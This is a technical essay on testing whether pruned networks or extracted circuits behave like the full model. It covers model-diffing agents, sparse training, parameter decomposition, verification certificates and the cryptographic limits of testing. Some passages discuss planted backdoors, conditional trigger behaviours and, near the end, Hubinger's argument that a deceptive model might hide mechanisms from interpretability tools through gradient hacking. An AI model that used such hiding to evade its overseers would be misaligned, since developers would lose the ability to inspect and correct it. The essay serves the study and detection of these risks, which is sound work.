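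One test model was a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gives unethical or dangerous advice had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 prompts) but an accuracy of 100%. A judge choosing at random would match on all 17 about once in 131,000 times. A second hypothesis, that the model gives shorter answers, had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%. A direct count confirmed that its answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original.

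A hypothesis with a frequency of 100% and an accuracy of 55% is much less convincing. Random choices on 500 prompts would reach at least 55% accuracy about once in 70 tries. If an evaluator tested 40 false hypotheses independently, the chance that at least one would do that well is 44%, so the number of hypotheses tested matters even when the prompts are new.

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the simpler one produced more general descriptions. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the simpler method found that one version used more tables, while the feature-based method found more vertical bars and hyphens. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

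They also searched for the positions where the two Gemini versions had the highest KL divergence relative to their uncertainty, then sampled 20 short continuations from each version. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as whether a formula had one or two dollar signs around it, so looking at the highest divergences may not reveal the most important differences.

Both methods missed the intended difference in a version of Gemma trained to assume that its user is a woman. They instead detected real side effects of the training, which were shorter, less detailed and more repetitive answers. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave much opportunity for the assumption to show. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of those from both models and still found no significant difference in how often the answers assumed a female user. The judge was also inconsistent, classifying two answers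 that contained "especially for women" in opposite ways.

### Letting the investigator choose its prompts

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* gives a language model access to both networks and lets it write its own prompts. The agent has ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each network. It must report either a difference it has tested or that it found none. The researchers started the agent from 50 different prompts for each pair of networks. They describe the rate of false findings on identical networks as low, and expect it to fall further if separate agents propose and check hypotheses.

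They also planted differences that appeared only under certain conditions, such as avoiding the letter "e" when the prompt contained quotation marks. The agent was better at identifying the changed behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In one case, a model used British spelling only when the prompt contained a spelling mistake. None of the 50 starting prompts contained one, and the agent reported a finding unrelated to spelling. For subtle changes, comparing two models almost always worked better than examining one alone.

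The agent also missed the trained assumption in Gemma, but it correctly reported that the altered model gave shorter answers with less formatting and explanation.

### Pruning may not leave a theme

Fine-tuning pushes a model's weights towards a particular kind of text, so the resulting changes often have an identifiable theme. Pruning by magnitude has no such target, and its damage may consist of small errors spread over many subjects. Behavioural diffing would then probably show that the pruned network's outputs are shorter, more repetitive or less accurate, as it did for Gemma, and this general damage could make a specific loss harder to notice.

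A control could help separate general pruning damage from the effects of a particular mask. The evaluator would prune a second copy of the full network with a different mask, chosen to give about the same mean divergence. Damage that appears in both copies is probably general, while a difference found in only one more likely depends on what that mask removed.

Pruning sometimes causes failures that share a theme. Rasymas and Kvedaras's pruned models lost much of their ability in Lithuanian but kept most of their English, and an agent that happened to write in Lithuanian would probably notice. A circuit may also fail in a recognisable way, because researchers choose its components for one task. But many circuits predict only a single token, so a judge has no long answer to read. The evaluator could instead give a language model two lists of prompts, one where the circuit's output diverges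 strongly from the original model's and one where it diverges little, and ask what distinguishes them.

When a difference survives testing on new prompts, the evaluator can estimate how common it is. Finding dangerous advice in responses to 17 of 500 prompts implies a true frequency of roughly 2% to 5% on prompts of that kind, if the judge was right each time. The evaluator can't make such an estimate for differences that nobody found, and Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can't detect what their methods missed. If a difference appears on one prompt in 1,000, and a method needs five examples to recognise a pattern, a sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 0.4% chance of containing enough examples. The evaluator would need about 9,200 prompts for a 95% chance, and would have to know how rare the difference was to choose that number.

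## Can a network be trained so that the removed part does not matter?

The tests described so far compare two finished networks. Researchers have also tried to train networks so that the removed part doesn't matter. One way is to hold most of the weights at zero throughout training, so that a small circuit is enough for each task, as OpenAI did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Another way is to start with an ordinary trained network and split its weights into thousands of small pieces. A second round of training then adjusts the pieces so that those not needed for a given input can be switched off without changing the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

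### Holding most weights at zero

OpenAI's researchers trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread one computation across many neurons.

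The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a list with one bracket or two. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69 nats.

Their circuits consist of nodes. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes a number. The search gives each node a score between −1 and 1, keeps the node if its score is above zero, and adjusts the scores to minimise

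task loss + λ · (number of nodes kept)

where λ sets the penalty per node. A small change in a score usually leaves the same nodes in place, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The researchers used the slope of a smooth curve instead. The circuit keeps the same nodes for every prompt and at every position.

At any given task loss, the circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The quotation-mark circuit described in the first section has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. A researcher could examine the other 32 one by one to work out when each would matter, without having to sample the right prompt. This would be harder for the circuit that counts nested brackets, which has only 4 connections but whose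 channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

Sparse training makes circuits smaller, but it does not penalise a model for depending on nodes outside them. The circuit search also minimises the loss on the right answers rather than the divergence from the full network. A circuit can therefore reach a loss of 0.15 nats partly by being right where the full network is wrong. After the search, the researchers rescaled and shifted the circuit's output scores because its confidence was often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

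Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so OpenAI's researchers don't expect to train leading models this way. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark's type and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. This suggests that the two models store that information in related ways, but not that they agree on rare inputs.

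### Why the removed nodes keep an average value

The researchers froze each removed node at its mean activation over all the training data, not just over the task's prompts. This keeps the mean from carrying information about the task, a problem mentioned in the first section.

The researchers also considered activation patching, which replaces a node's value with its value on a paired prompt. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching doesn't change any node that carries the name. A circuit could pass the test without the components that copy the name, even though the model needs them. Patching gave better scores in early experiments, but they found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

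Causal scrubbing is stricter than mean ablation because it requires a circuit to work even when each removed node takes any value it had on the training data. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet this standard, and that it was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation in early results. They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. An unusual combination of averages can disturb the circuit only if the circuit depends on the removed nodes, and the disturbance should usually raise the loss.

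This argument reasonably supports a claim about loss, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the circuit matches the full network, because freezing a node that causes some of the full network's mistakes also lowers the loss.

### Checks beyond average task loss

OpenAI's deletion test, described in the first section, shows that each circuit matters, but not that the rest of the network is unimportant.

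A more informative check used the bracket-counting circuit to predict the full network's mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the preceding text, and closes the list with two brackets if the average is high enough. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should therefore make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and it did. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model use only one bracket, which the researchers confirmed on the unpruned model with lists of up to about 70 elements.

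These predictions are good evidence that the circuit describes something the full network does, including on inputs unlike those used to find it. But the researchers chose the prompts by looking for weaknesses in the circuit, so the prompts were unlikely to activate an unrelated mechanism in the removed part.

They also examined the circuits' nodes across all the training data. In the quotation-mark circuit, some nodes had the same meaning as on the task, but others did not. One part of the circuit seemed to have a constant value. Fixing it at that value everywhere raised the average loss on the training data by 0.000026 nats, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147 nats. Both figures are averages, so the effect on a few inputs could still be large.

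*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests whether single weights can be understood over the full training distribution, using an automated process based on a language model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates OpenAI's main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the model's true computations.

### Parts that cancel

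In the first section's example, removing component A alone lowers the score of the right answer by 3, and removing component B alone raises it by 3. Removing both together hides the importance of each because their effects cancel.

Mean ablation has the same problem. Suppose A outputs 3 + *z* and B outputs −3 − *z*, where *z* varies between inputs and averages zero. Their sum is always zero, and it stays zero when both are replaced by their means. Resample ablation doesn't help if both replacements come from a single other input, because they still cancel. The dependence shows up only if A and B receive values from different inputs, or if the evaluator removes one and keeps the other.

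In the first section's example, the danger was an unusual input that activates A but not B. Removing only B on an ordinary input creates much the same situation, so an evaluator can discover the dependence without finding the unusual input.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts is fully or partly removed. Under this rule, A and B both count as important.

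The rule also excludes explanations that only memorise answers. For example, someone could invent a separate component for each training text that reproduces the full network's output on that text, plus one more component that makes them all add up to the original weights. Switching on only the matching component would give the right output for every training text, but the components would reveal nothing about how the network works and would be useless on new text. They fail the stricter test because leaving some of the other components on would generally disrupt the output.

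### Splitting the weights into removable pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed an earlier version of the method and tested it on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. The 2026 version writes each weight matrix *W* as

*W* = Σ *U*ᵢ*V*ᵢᵀ + Δ

Each *U*ᵢ*V*ᵢᵀ is a subcomponent, a matrix built from two lists of numbers, *U*ᵢ and *V*ᵢ. It multiplies the incoming activations by *V*ᵢ, adds the products to get one number, and outputs that number times *U*ᵢ. For example, if *V* is (1, 2), *U* is (0, 3) and the activations are (4, 1), the number is 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 and the output is (0, 18). A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

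Δ is the difference between the original weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, so adding Δ to that sum gives exactly the original matrix.

A second neural network estimates the causal importance of each subcomponent at each position in a text, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. A subcomponent must stay on if *g* is 1, but partly or fully switching it off should leave the output unchanged if *g* is 0. The leftover always has an importance of 0, so the network is supposed to work without it on every input.

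To test these claims, the method multiplies each piece by a mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) · *r*

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1. One with an importance of 0.3 can have any mask from 0.3 to 1, and the leftover can have any mask from 0 to 1. The masked matrix is Σ *m*ᵢ*U*ᵢ*V*ᵢᵀ + *m*Δ, where the last *m* is the leftover's own mask.

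Checking every possible set of masks is impossible, so training uses two kinds of sample:

stochastic loss = average of KL(full, masked) over random values of *r*

adversarial loss = largest KL(full, masked) that a search over *r* can find

The search uses gradient ascent, as in the earlier section on searching for inputs, but it changes the masks and keeps the text fixed. Training minimises half of each loss plus three penalties. The first penalises high importance values, because otherwise the method could mark every subcomponent as important and leave nothing to remove. The second penalises subcomponents that serve several unrelated purposes. The third penalises the squared size of the leftover.

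### Why random masks are not enough

Suppose 1,000 supposedly unimportant pieces each change the score of the right answer by 0.1, half raising it and half lowering it. Removing all of them leaves the score unchanged. Random masks typically change the score by about 0.9, because most of the effects still cancel. But a mask that removes only the 500 pieces that raise the score lowers it by 50, and random sampling would essentially never find that mask.

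When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network without the adversarial loss, a search could find masks that made its outputs worse than random guessing.

They also give an example of a circuit that passes the usual tests but fails this one. Given the text "< u , v", the full model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547. They found a circuit of 14 subcomponents that also predicts ">" when everything else is off. Removing two of those subcomponents from the full model reduces the probability to 0.046, so they clearly matter to its prediction. But the circuit fails completely when a search can switch other subcomponents partly back on. For a similar prediction two tokens earlier, after "u", a circuit found with adversarial masks had 162 subcomponents.

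Neither removing everything outside the 14-subcomponent circuit nor removing the circuit itself would have shown any sign of this. OpenAI's researchers used both tests on their sparse circuits.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that was trained on a large text collection called the Pile. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use after training. On average, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero at any one position.

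The table shows the model's average loss in nats with different masks. The leftover is removed in every row except the first. The last column shows how far through its original training the full model was when it reached the same loss.

| What stays on | Average loss | Share of original training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9 |
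| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the loss by 0.23 nats. This increase is small, but it returns the loss to its level after about an eighth of the model's training, as the last column shows.

Bushnaq and colleagues then searched for the worst masks on a batch of 128 texts, each 512 tokens long. The masks could fully remove only pieces that the method had rated as unimportant.

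| Search steps | KL divergence from the full model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge from the full model by at most 10.8 nats. At 160 steps, the masked model was already far worse than that, even though training had included the adversarial loss. The divergence was still rising between 160 and 320 steps, so 40.2 nats is a lower limit on the worst case. The search used in training took only three steps per batch, though it kept its masks from one batch to the next and continued improving them.

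Training against many masks made the decomposition more consistent across tests. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with transcoders, which are separately trained substitutes for a network's layers. One set of transcoders raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats when each substitute received activations from the unmodified network, as in training, but by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when each received the output of the substitutes before it. The decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in both tests and in a third that replaced one layer at a time. It was less accurate than the best transcoders under their training conditions, but more accurate when the substitutes ran in sequence.

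Different runs of the method also produce different subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run and scored their similarity, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. They suggest that several equally valid decompositions may exist. If so, a mechanism that is in the leftover in one run could belong to a named subcomponent in another.

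### What the results show about the leftover

Removing the leftover alone raises the average loss from 2.71 to 2.72 nats. This is encouraging, but the 0.01-nat increase could also come from a 10-nat increase at one position in 1,000. Increases and decreases in loss could also cancel, as the second section explained. Measuring the KL divergence with only the leftover removed would at least prevent cancellation.

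The divergence of 40.2 nats does not show that the leftover matters either. The search could change the masks of the leftover and of thousands of subcomponents at the same time, so the divergence may have come entirely from the subcomponents. An evaluator could isolate the leftover's effect by keeping every subcomponent fully on and searching only over the leftover's masks. With one mask per matrix, there would be 24 numbers to search.

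The leftover's small size is also weak evidence that it does not matter. Its mean squared value was 0.0000024 per weight, so a typical weight in it is about 0.0015. One of the model's larger matrices connects 768 inputs to 3,072 neurons. If the leftover there is spread evenly like random noise, it changes each neuron's sum by about 0.04 on an input of normal size. But if the same total is concentrated in one neuron and one direction of the input, an input of that size pointing exactly in that direction would change the neuron's sum by about 66. Training would penalise this extreme case if it affected the training texts, but if it affected just the kinds of text absent from training, only the penalty on size would discourage it.

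If a mechanism acts during training, its rarity matters less than it does for average loss. With the penalty weights Bushnaq and colleagues use, keeping a rarely used subcomponent on at one position adds about as much to the training loss as a divergence of 0.0003 nats there. Training therefore favours keeping the subcomponent on wherever removing it would cause a larger divergence, however rarely that happens. But the network that estimates importance has to learn to recognise those positions. Training processed about 13 billion positions, so a mechanism that acts once in 100 million positions would have appeared only about 130 times.

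### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition should not have to withstand every possible mask. Networks can store more circuits than they have neurons, so unused circuits still add a little interference to the output. This interference normally cancels because the circuits' effects are unrelated. A search free to choose masks for one input could remove all the interference in one direction and keep the rest, which would no longer cancel, as in the example of 1,000 pieces. The method would then have to count all those circuits as important, although the network is hardly using them.

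They make the search use the same masks for every text in a batch, which should separate interference from systematic faults. In the example, if the direction of each piece's effect varied at random between texts, a mask chosen to lower the score on all 128 texts would lower it by only about 3.5 on average, instead of 50. If the pieces had the same effects on every text, the shared mask would still lower the score by 50.

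But the search that reached 40.2 nats shared its masks across 128 texts, so interference on a single text cannot explain that result. The search could adjust tens of thousands of subcomponents, so it may still have tuned the masks to that batch. An evaluator could test this by applying the same masks to a new batch. The fault would be systematic if the divergence stayed near 40 nats, but the argument about interference would look much stronger if it fell to around 1 nat.

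Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is needed, and they suspect that substantially more is achievable. They suggest considering which pieces someone might realistically remove. For example, an engineer who wants a model to forget biology might remove the subcomponents that matter only for biology, and would need the model to behave the same on other subjects. Masks that remove those subcomponents are very unlikely to match the interference on some unrelated text.

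This standard is sensible for editing a model, because the engineer knows which masks will be used. It is less helpful for showing that a removed part is unimportant on unfamiliar inputs, which might activate a combination of pieces that nobody would have chosen. Under the interference argument, unused circuits also affect the output slightly, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe an explanation that omits these circuits as mostly rather than completely faithful.

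### Worst-case masks and worst-case inputs

A search for the worst masks on ordinary texts cannot replace a search for the worst inputs, because masks can only reduce what a piece contributes, while an unusual input can increase it. In the first section's neuron, which computes 0.9*a* + 0.05*b*, masking the second term on an ordinary input changes the sum by at most about 0.05. That test would not show that the term adds 2 on the unusual input where *b* is 40.

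The search also cannot detect a piece that contributes exactly zero on the test texts, because zero times any mask is still zero. This applies to the unit with a threshold of 5 in the section on searching for inputs, if the mask multiplies the unit's output.

The masks in this method multiply pieces of the weights, so they can sometimes switch on a neuron that is off. Suppose one subcomponent adds 6 to the neuron's input and another subtracts 5, leaving a total of 1, which is below the threshold. Removing the second raises the total to 6 and switches the neuron on. This could reveal a mechanism that ordinary texts never activate, but it could also create a state that no text would produce.

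Testing with worst-case masks can therefore reveal problems that a search over inputs would miss, but it can also flag failures that no input would cause. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's results showed how much a circuit's divergence can depend on the replacement values as well as the input.

Unfamiliar inputs create a further difficulty for this method because it removes different subcomponents at each position, and the network that estimates importance has to choose the right ones. Judging by its listed dimensions, that network has about 540 million weights, compared with about 28 million in the matrices it helps explain. It was trained on the same kind of text as the rest of the method, so on unfamiliar text it may give zero importance to a subcomponent that the full network needs, even if the subcomponents themselves are accurate.

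An evaluator can test whether the removed part matters by searching for texts on which the outputs of the full model and the masked model differ. It would be best to run the search twice, once with only the leftover removed and once with every supposedly unimportant piece removed. If the outputs differ on a text only in the second search, that would suggest a problem with the importance estimates or the subcomponents, not with the leftover alone.

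## Can a hidden difference ever be ruled out?

Only a proof can put an upper limit on the worst-case gap between the full and pruned networks. Such a proof, called a certificate, shows that the gap stays within a stated tolerance on every input in a stated region, including those nobody has run. If a rare mechanism in the removed part could push the gap past the tolerance anywhere in that region, no valid certificate exists.

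### A bound from the removed weights

The simplest certificate needs only the removed weights and a limit on the size of the input. A layer multiplies its input *x*, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights. Let *R* be the matrix that holds the removed weights and has zeros everywhere else, so that pruning changes the layer's output by *Rx*. Each entry of *Rx* comes from multiplying one row of *R* by *x* and adding up the products. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits each entry to the length of the row times the length of *x*. Squaring these limits and adding them over all the rows gives

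‖*Rx*‖ ≤ ‖*R*‖ · ‖*x*‖

where ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x* and ‖*R*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared removed weights.

*Lookahead* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses this bound to explain magnitude pruning. For a given number of removed weights, removing the smallest ones minimizes ‖*R*‖ and so gives the lowest bound the formula allows for one layer.

For the neuron in the first section, 0.9*a* + 0.05*b*, ‖*R*‖ is 0.05. On the unusual input where *b* is 40, ‖*x*‖ is about 40 and the bound is 2.0, which is also the actual change. An evaluator who knows how large *b* can get would therefore know that pruning could change the output this much, even without finding that input.

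The bound becomes looser when it passes through another layer. If a first layer computes *x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ and 0.04*x*₁ + *x*₂, removing the two small weights makes ‖*R*‖ equal to √(0.03² + 0.04²), or 0.05. An input of (3, 4) has length 5, so the layer's output can change by at most 0.25. Each of the two output numbers actually changes by 0.12, so the whole change has length 0.17.

A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the limit of 0.25 still holds after it. If the second layer computes 3*h*₁ − 4*h*₂ from the results, its weights have length 5, and the limit becomes 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. The true output goes from −7.12 to −7, a change of only 0.12. The two errors nearly cancel, but the bound has to allow for the case in which they add up. (If pruning also removed weights from the second layer, the bound would gain a second term, the length of those weights times the length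 of the pruned network's activations.)

After two layers, the limit is about ten times the actual change. Ten more layers that could each double a difference would raise the limit to 1,280, even if the actual change never grew.

Park and colleagues point out a related weakness in judging one layer at a time. If the next layer multiplies a neuron's output by a very large weight, removing a tiny weight that feeds the neuron can greatly change the final output. Their method scores each weight by multiplying its size by the length of the vector of weights entering its input neuron and the length of the vector of weights leaving its output neuron. In a digit classifier without ReLUs, reduced to 1.28% of its weights and not retrained, this method reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for magnitude pruning. The score helps to choose which weights to remove, but it doesn't guarantee that the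 pruned network will behave like the original.

Most language models rescale the input to each layer to a roughly fixed length, which limits ‖*x*‖ for every possible text. The figure of 66 in the previous section comes from this limit. It is the length of the leftover weights in that matrix, about 2.4, multiplied by the length of the input, about 28. The bound of 66 applies to unfamiliar texts as much as to familiar ones, but it is far too high to be reassuring and covers only one layer.

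### Giving both networks the same input

Tighter certificates use the fact that both networks receive the same input. Suppose the full network computes *x* and the pruned one computes 0.9*x*, for *x* between 0 and 10. An evaluator who bounds each network separately finds outputs from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 9, and can only conclude that the gap is at most 10. An evaluator who bounds the gap directly, as 0.1*x*, finds that it is at most 1.

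Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this idea to circuits. They copy the full network, hold the components outside the circuit at zero in the copy, and join the copy and the original into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a program called a verifier to check whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance.

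The verifier works out the range of values each ReLU could receive over the region. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU behaves like a straight line. If the range includes zero, the ReLU is undecided, and the verifier encloses it between straight lines. This keeps the calculation easy but makes the final range too wide. If the widened range for the gap still fits within the tolerance, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off, and bounds each separately. Thirty undecided ReLUs could produce about a billion cases, so Hadad and colleagues stopped each query after 45 seconds of splitting.

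They found circuits by going through the full network from the last layers to the first and removing each component if the verifier could certify the circuit without it. For comparison, they ran the same procedure but checked only whether the circuit stayed within the tolerance on three test images. The table shows how often these comparison circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region around their images. For the certified circuits, the figure is 100% by construction.

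| Task | Components in full network | Change allowed per pixel | Components kept, three images checked | Of these circuits, within tolerance over region (%) | Components kept, certified | Minutes per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 | ±0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 10 |
| Small photographs | 72 | ±0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5 | 19.2 | 50 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | ±0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 17 |
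| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | ±0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 3 |

The components are neurons in the digit classifier and filters in the others. The paper gives 31 neurons for the digit classifier, but its layer sizes add up to 34. Each comparison circuit took less than a third of a second.

More than half of the comparison circuits failed somewhere close to images on which they had passed, and keeping one to three more components usually prevented this. Three images are a very small test, though, and easy to improve on. A gradient search around each image would probably have found many of the same failures in far less time than the verifier needed. The main advantage of the certificates is that they also establish when no failure exists.

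### What these certificates cover

The regions are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, a change of ±0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ±0.001 allowed for traffic signs is a quarter of one step, so the region around a photograph contains no other image that the file format could store.

Little can be pruned when the certificate must cover a larger region. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of ±0.05 on the digits, the certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the comparison circuits stayed within the tolerance. At ±0.01, the certified taxiing circuits kept 7.9 of 8 filters. The circuit sizes alone don't show whether nearly every component matters somewhere in the larger region or the verifier ran out of time on components that were safe to remove.

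For the three classifiers, the tolerance also applies only to the logit of the correct class, which may differ by up to 2 for digits and photographs and up to 5 for traffic signs. A circuit could match that logit exactly and still raise another class's logit enough to change the answer, so the certificate does not limit the KL divergence.

In another test on digits, Hadad and colleagues required every logit to stay within 4 of the original, and the certified circuits kept 28.1 neurons. This stricter condition still allows a KL divergence of up to about 4.9 nats, which an evaluator would consider a severe failure in an ordinary test.

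*Verified Relative Safety Margins for Neural Network Twins* (Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) bounds a more useful quantity, the relative margin. A network's margin between two classes is the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. If the full network gives the right class 0.9 and its rival 0.1, its margin is 9. If the pruned network gives them 0.8 and 0.2, its margin is 4. The relative margin is the pruned network's margin divided by the full network's, or 4/9. Its logarithm equals the change in the gap between the two logits, which a verifier can bound from above and below over a region of inputs. If the logarithm stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 for the right class against every rival, the KL divergence could not exceed 0.005 nats anywhere in the region.

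Baninajjar and colleagues mainly asked which network had the larger margins. They tested magnitude-pruned digit classifiers with seven layers of 200 neurons, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.001. The heavier the pruning, the more often they could prove that the original had larger margins than the pruned network for every allowed change. They suggest that a lightly pruned network may be too similar to the original for either to have larger margins in every case. They also suggest that zeroed weights make a network easier to verify, so the trend may partly reflect the verification method.

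Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the replacement values. They kept the circuit's own input fixed and let the removed components take any values that some input in the region would produce. This is resample ablation, except that it covers every allowed replacement instead of a random few. Only 38% to 58% of circuits found with zero ablation, and 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation, stayed within the tolerance. Certifying a circuit for photographs this way took an average of 90 minutes, and the circuit kept 66 of the 72 filters.

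Even a perfect match on every possible input does not identify the mechanism that the full network uses. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. It has six parts and combines them with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The parts mostly cancel, so the network always outputs *x*₂. One part computes *x*₂ alone. Two others, which compute *x*₁ and *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, also give *x*₂ when combined. These two circuits share no parts, yet both match the full network on all four inputs, so a researcher who proved that one matches would still know nothing about the other.

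### The distance to language models

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most capable models, though they expect rapid progress. The largest network they certified has about 273,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million parameters, about 245 times as many, and an 8-billion-parameter model has about 29,000 times as many. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-hard, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

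Text also lacks an obvious region to certify. Slightly brightening a photograph gives another photograph, but slightly changing a token's embedding usually gives a point that doesn't correspond to any token, so a certificate around one sentence's embeddings might cover no other sentence. And if the full network contains a unit that switches on only far from ordinary inputs, like the one with a threshold of 5 in the section on searching, certificates around ordinary inputs won't cover the inputs that switch it on.

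For narrow tasks, an evaluator can sometimes test every input instead. Suppose a task like indirect object identification uses 15 sentence templates, 100 names, 8 objects and 8 places. That makes 15 × 100 × 99 × 8 × 8, or about 9.5 million sentences, and a small model and its circuit could process them all. With mean ablation, which gives the same output every time, the largest divergence found would be the exact worst case for the task. The result would not cover sentences with words outside these lists, such as a ninth object.

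### Differences that no efficient test can find

Where evaluators can't prove that two networks behave the same, they have to rely on tests, and results from cryptography show that no efficient test can work in every case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that someone can alter a classifier so that no efficient procedure will find the difference by running the altered and original versions on inputs of its choice. For some restricted kinds of network, even a procedure with access to the weights won't find it. Both results depend on standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The language models trained to misbehave only after pruning, mentioned in the section on searching, contain another kind of planted difference.

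These results rule out a general guarantee from testing, but an evaluator can still reject a network that might contain a hidden difference. The evaluator knows exactly which weights were removed. If those weights could greatly change the output on some input that nobody can find, there is no valid certificate that removing them is harmless, and an evaluator who requires one will refuse to call them unimportant. That evaluator will also reject many harmless removals, because loose bounds and slow verifiers fail to certify those too.

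*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the easier problem of recognising a dangerous input when it arrives. In its game, an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on one special input and the same almost everywhere else. A defender receives either the original or the altered function, together with an input, and must decide whether the input is the special one. The defender has a chance only because the attacker's method must work for a special input drawn at random.

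The defender can detect the alteration when functions of that kind are easy to learn from examples. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, trains a new function on the results, and compares the two on the input being checked. If the suspect function was altered at that input, the random examples almost certainly didn't include it, so the new function will probably give the ordinary answer there and the two will disagree. For decision trees, detection is easier than learning. But under stronger cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can succeed if the function may be any program of reasonable size, and a large neural network can represent such programs.

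Someone who prunes a network has an advantage over this defender because they still have the original network. Running both networks on each input as it arrives reveals any disagreement on that input, however well hidden it was. An engineer who pruned the network to save computation would lose that saving by running both. A researcher studying a circuit is already running the full network, so adding the circuit at most roughly doubles the computation. The practical difficulty is false alarms. If the two networks' top tokens differ at 2% of positions, a 500-token answer will raise about ten.

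### Would ordinary training hide anything important?

The cryptographic results assume that someone planted the difference on purpose. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training could produce a similarly hidden difference. An early version of this dispute followed a concern raised in 2020 about the 5% of a network's weights that remained unexplained.

Hubinger thought that something as important as deception, or a part of the network that searches for ways to reach its own goal, would stay in the unexplained remainder only if the model actively hid it. It might do this through gradient hacking, which means behaving during training in ways that influence how training changes it. He hypothesized that such machinery was quite unlikely to be obscured by chance. If he is right, partial understanding could be enough, because developers could use their tools from the start of training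 to steer the model away from deception, before there was a deceptive model to hide anything. He accepted that training against the tools might teach a model to evade them, but expected this to be much easier to handle than a model that was actively deceptive.

One reply was that some obfuscation happens by default, and that the open question is whether it can hide anything big. For example, a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, might learn to behave as a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states according to simple rules. Those rules could be hard to recover from the weights even though the network uses them constantly. A counterargument is that trained networks learn from a world with recognisable, recurring structure, so they should be easier to interpret than something like a cryptographic hash.

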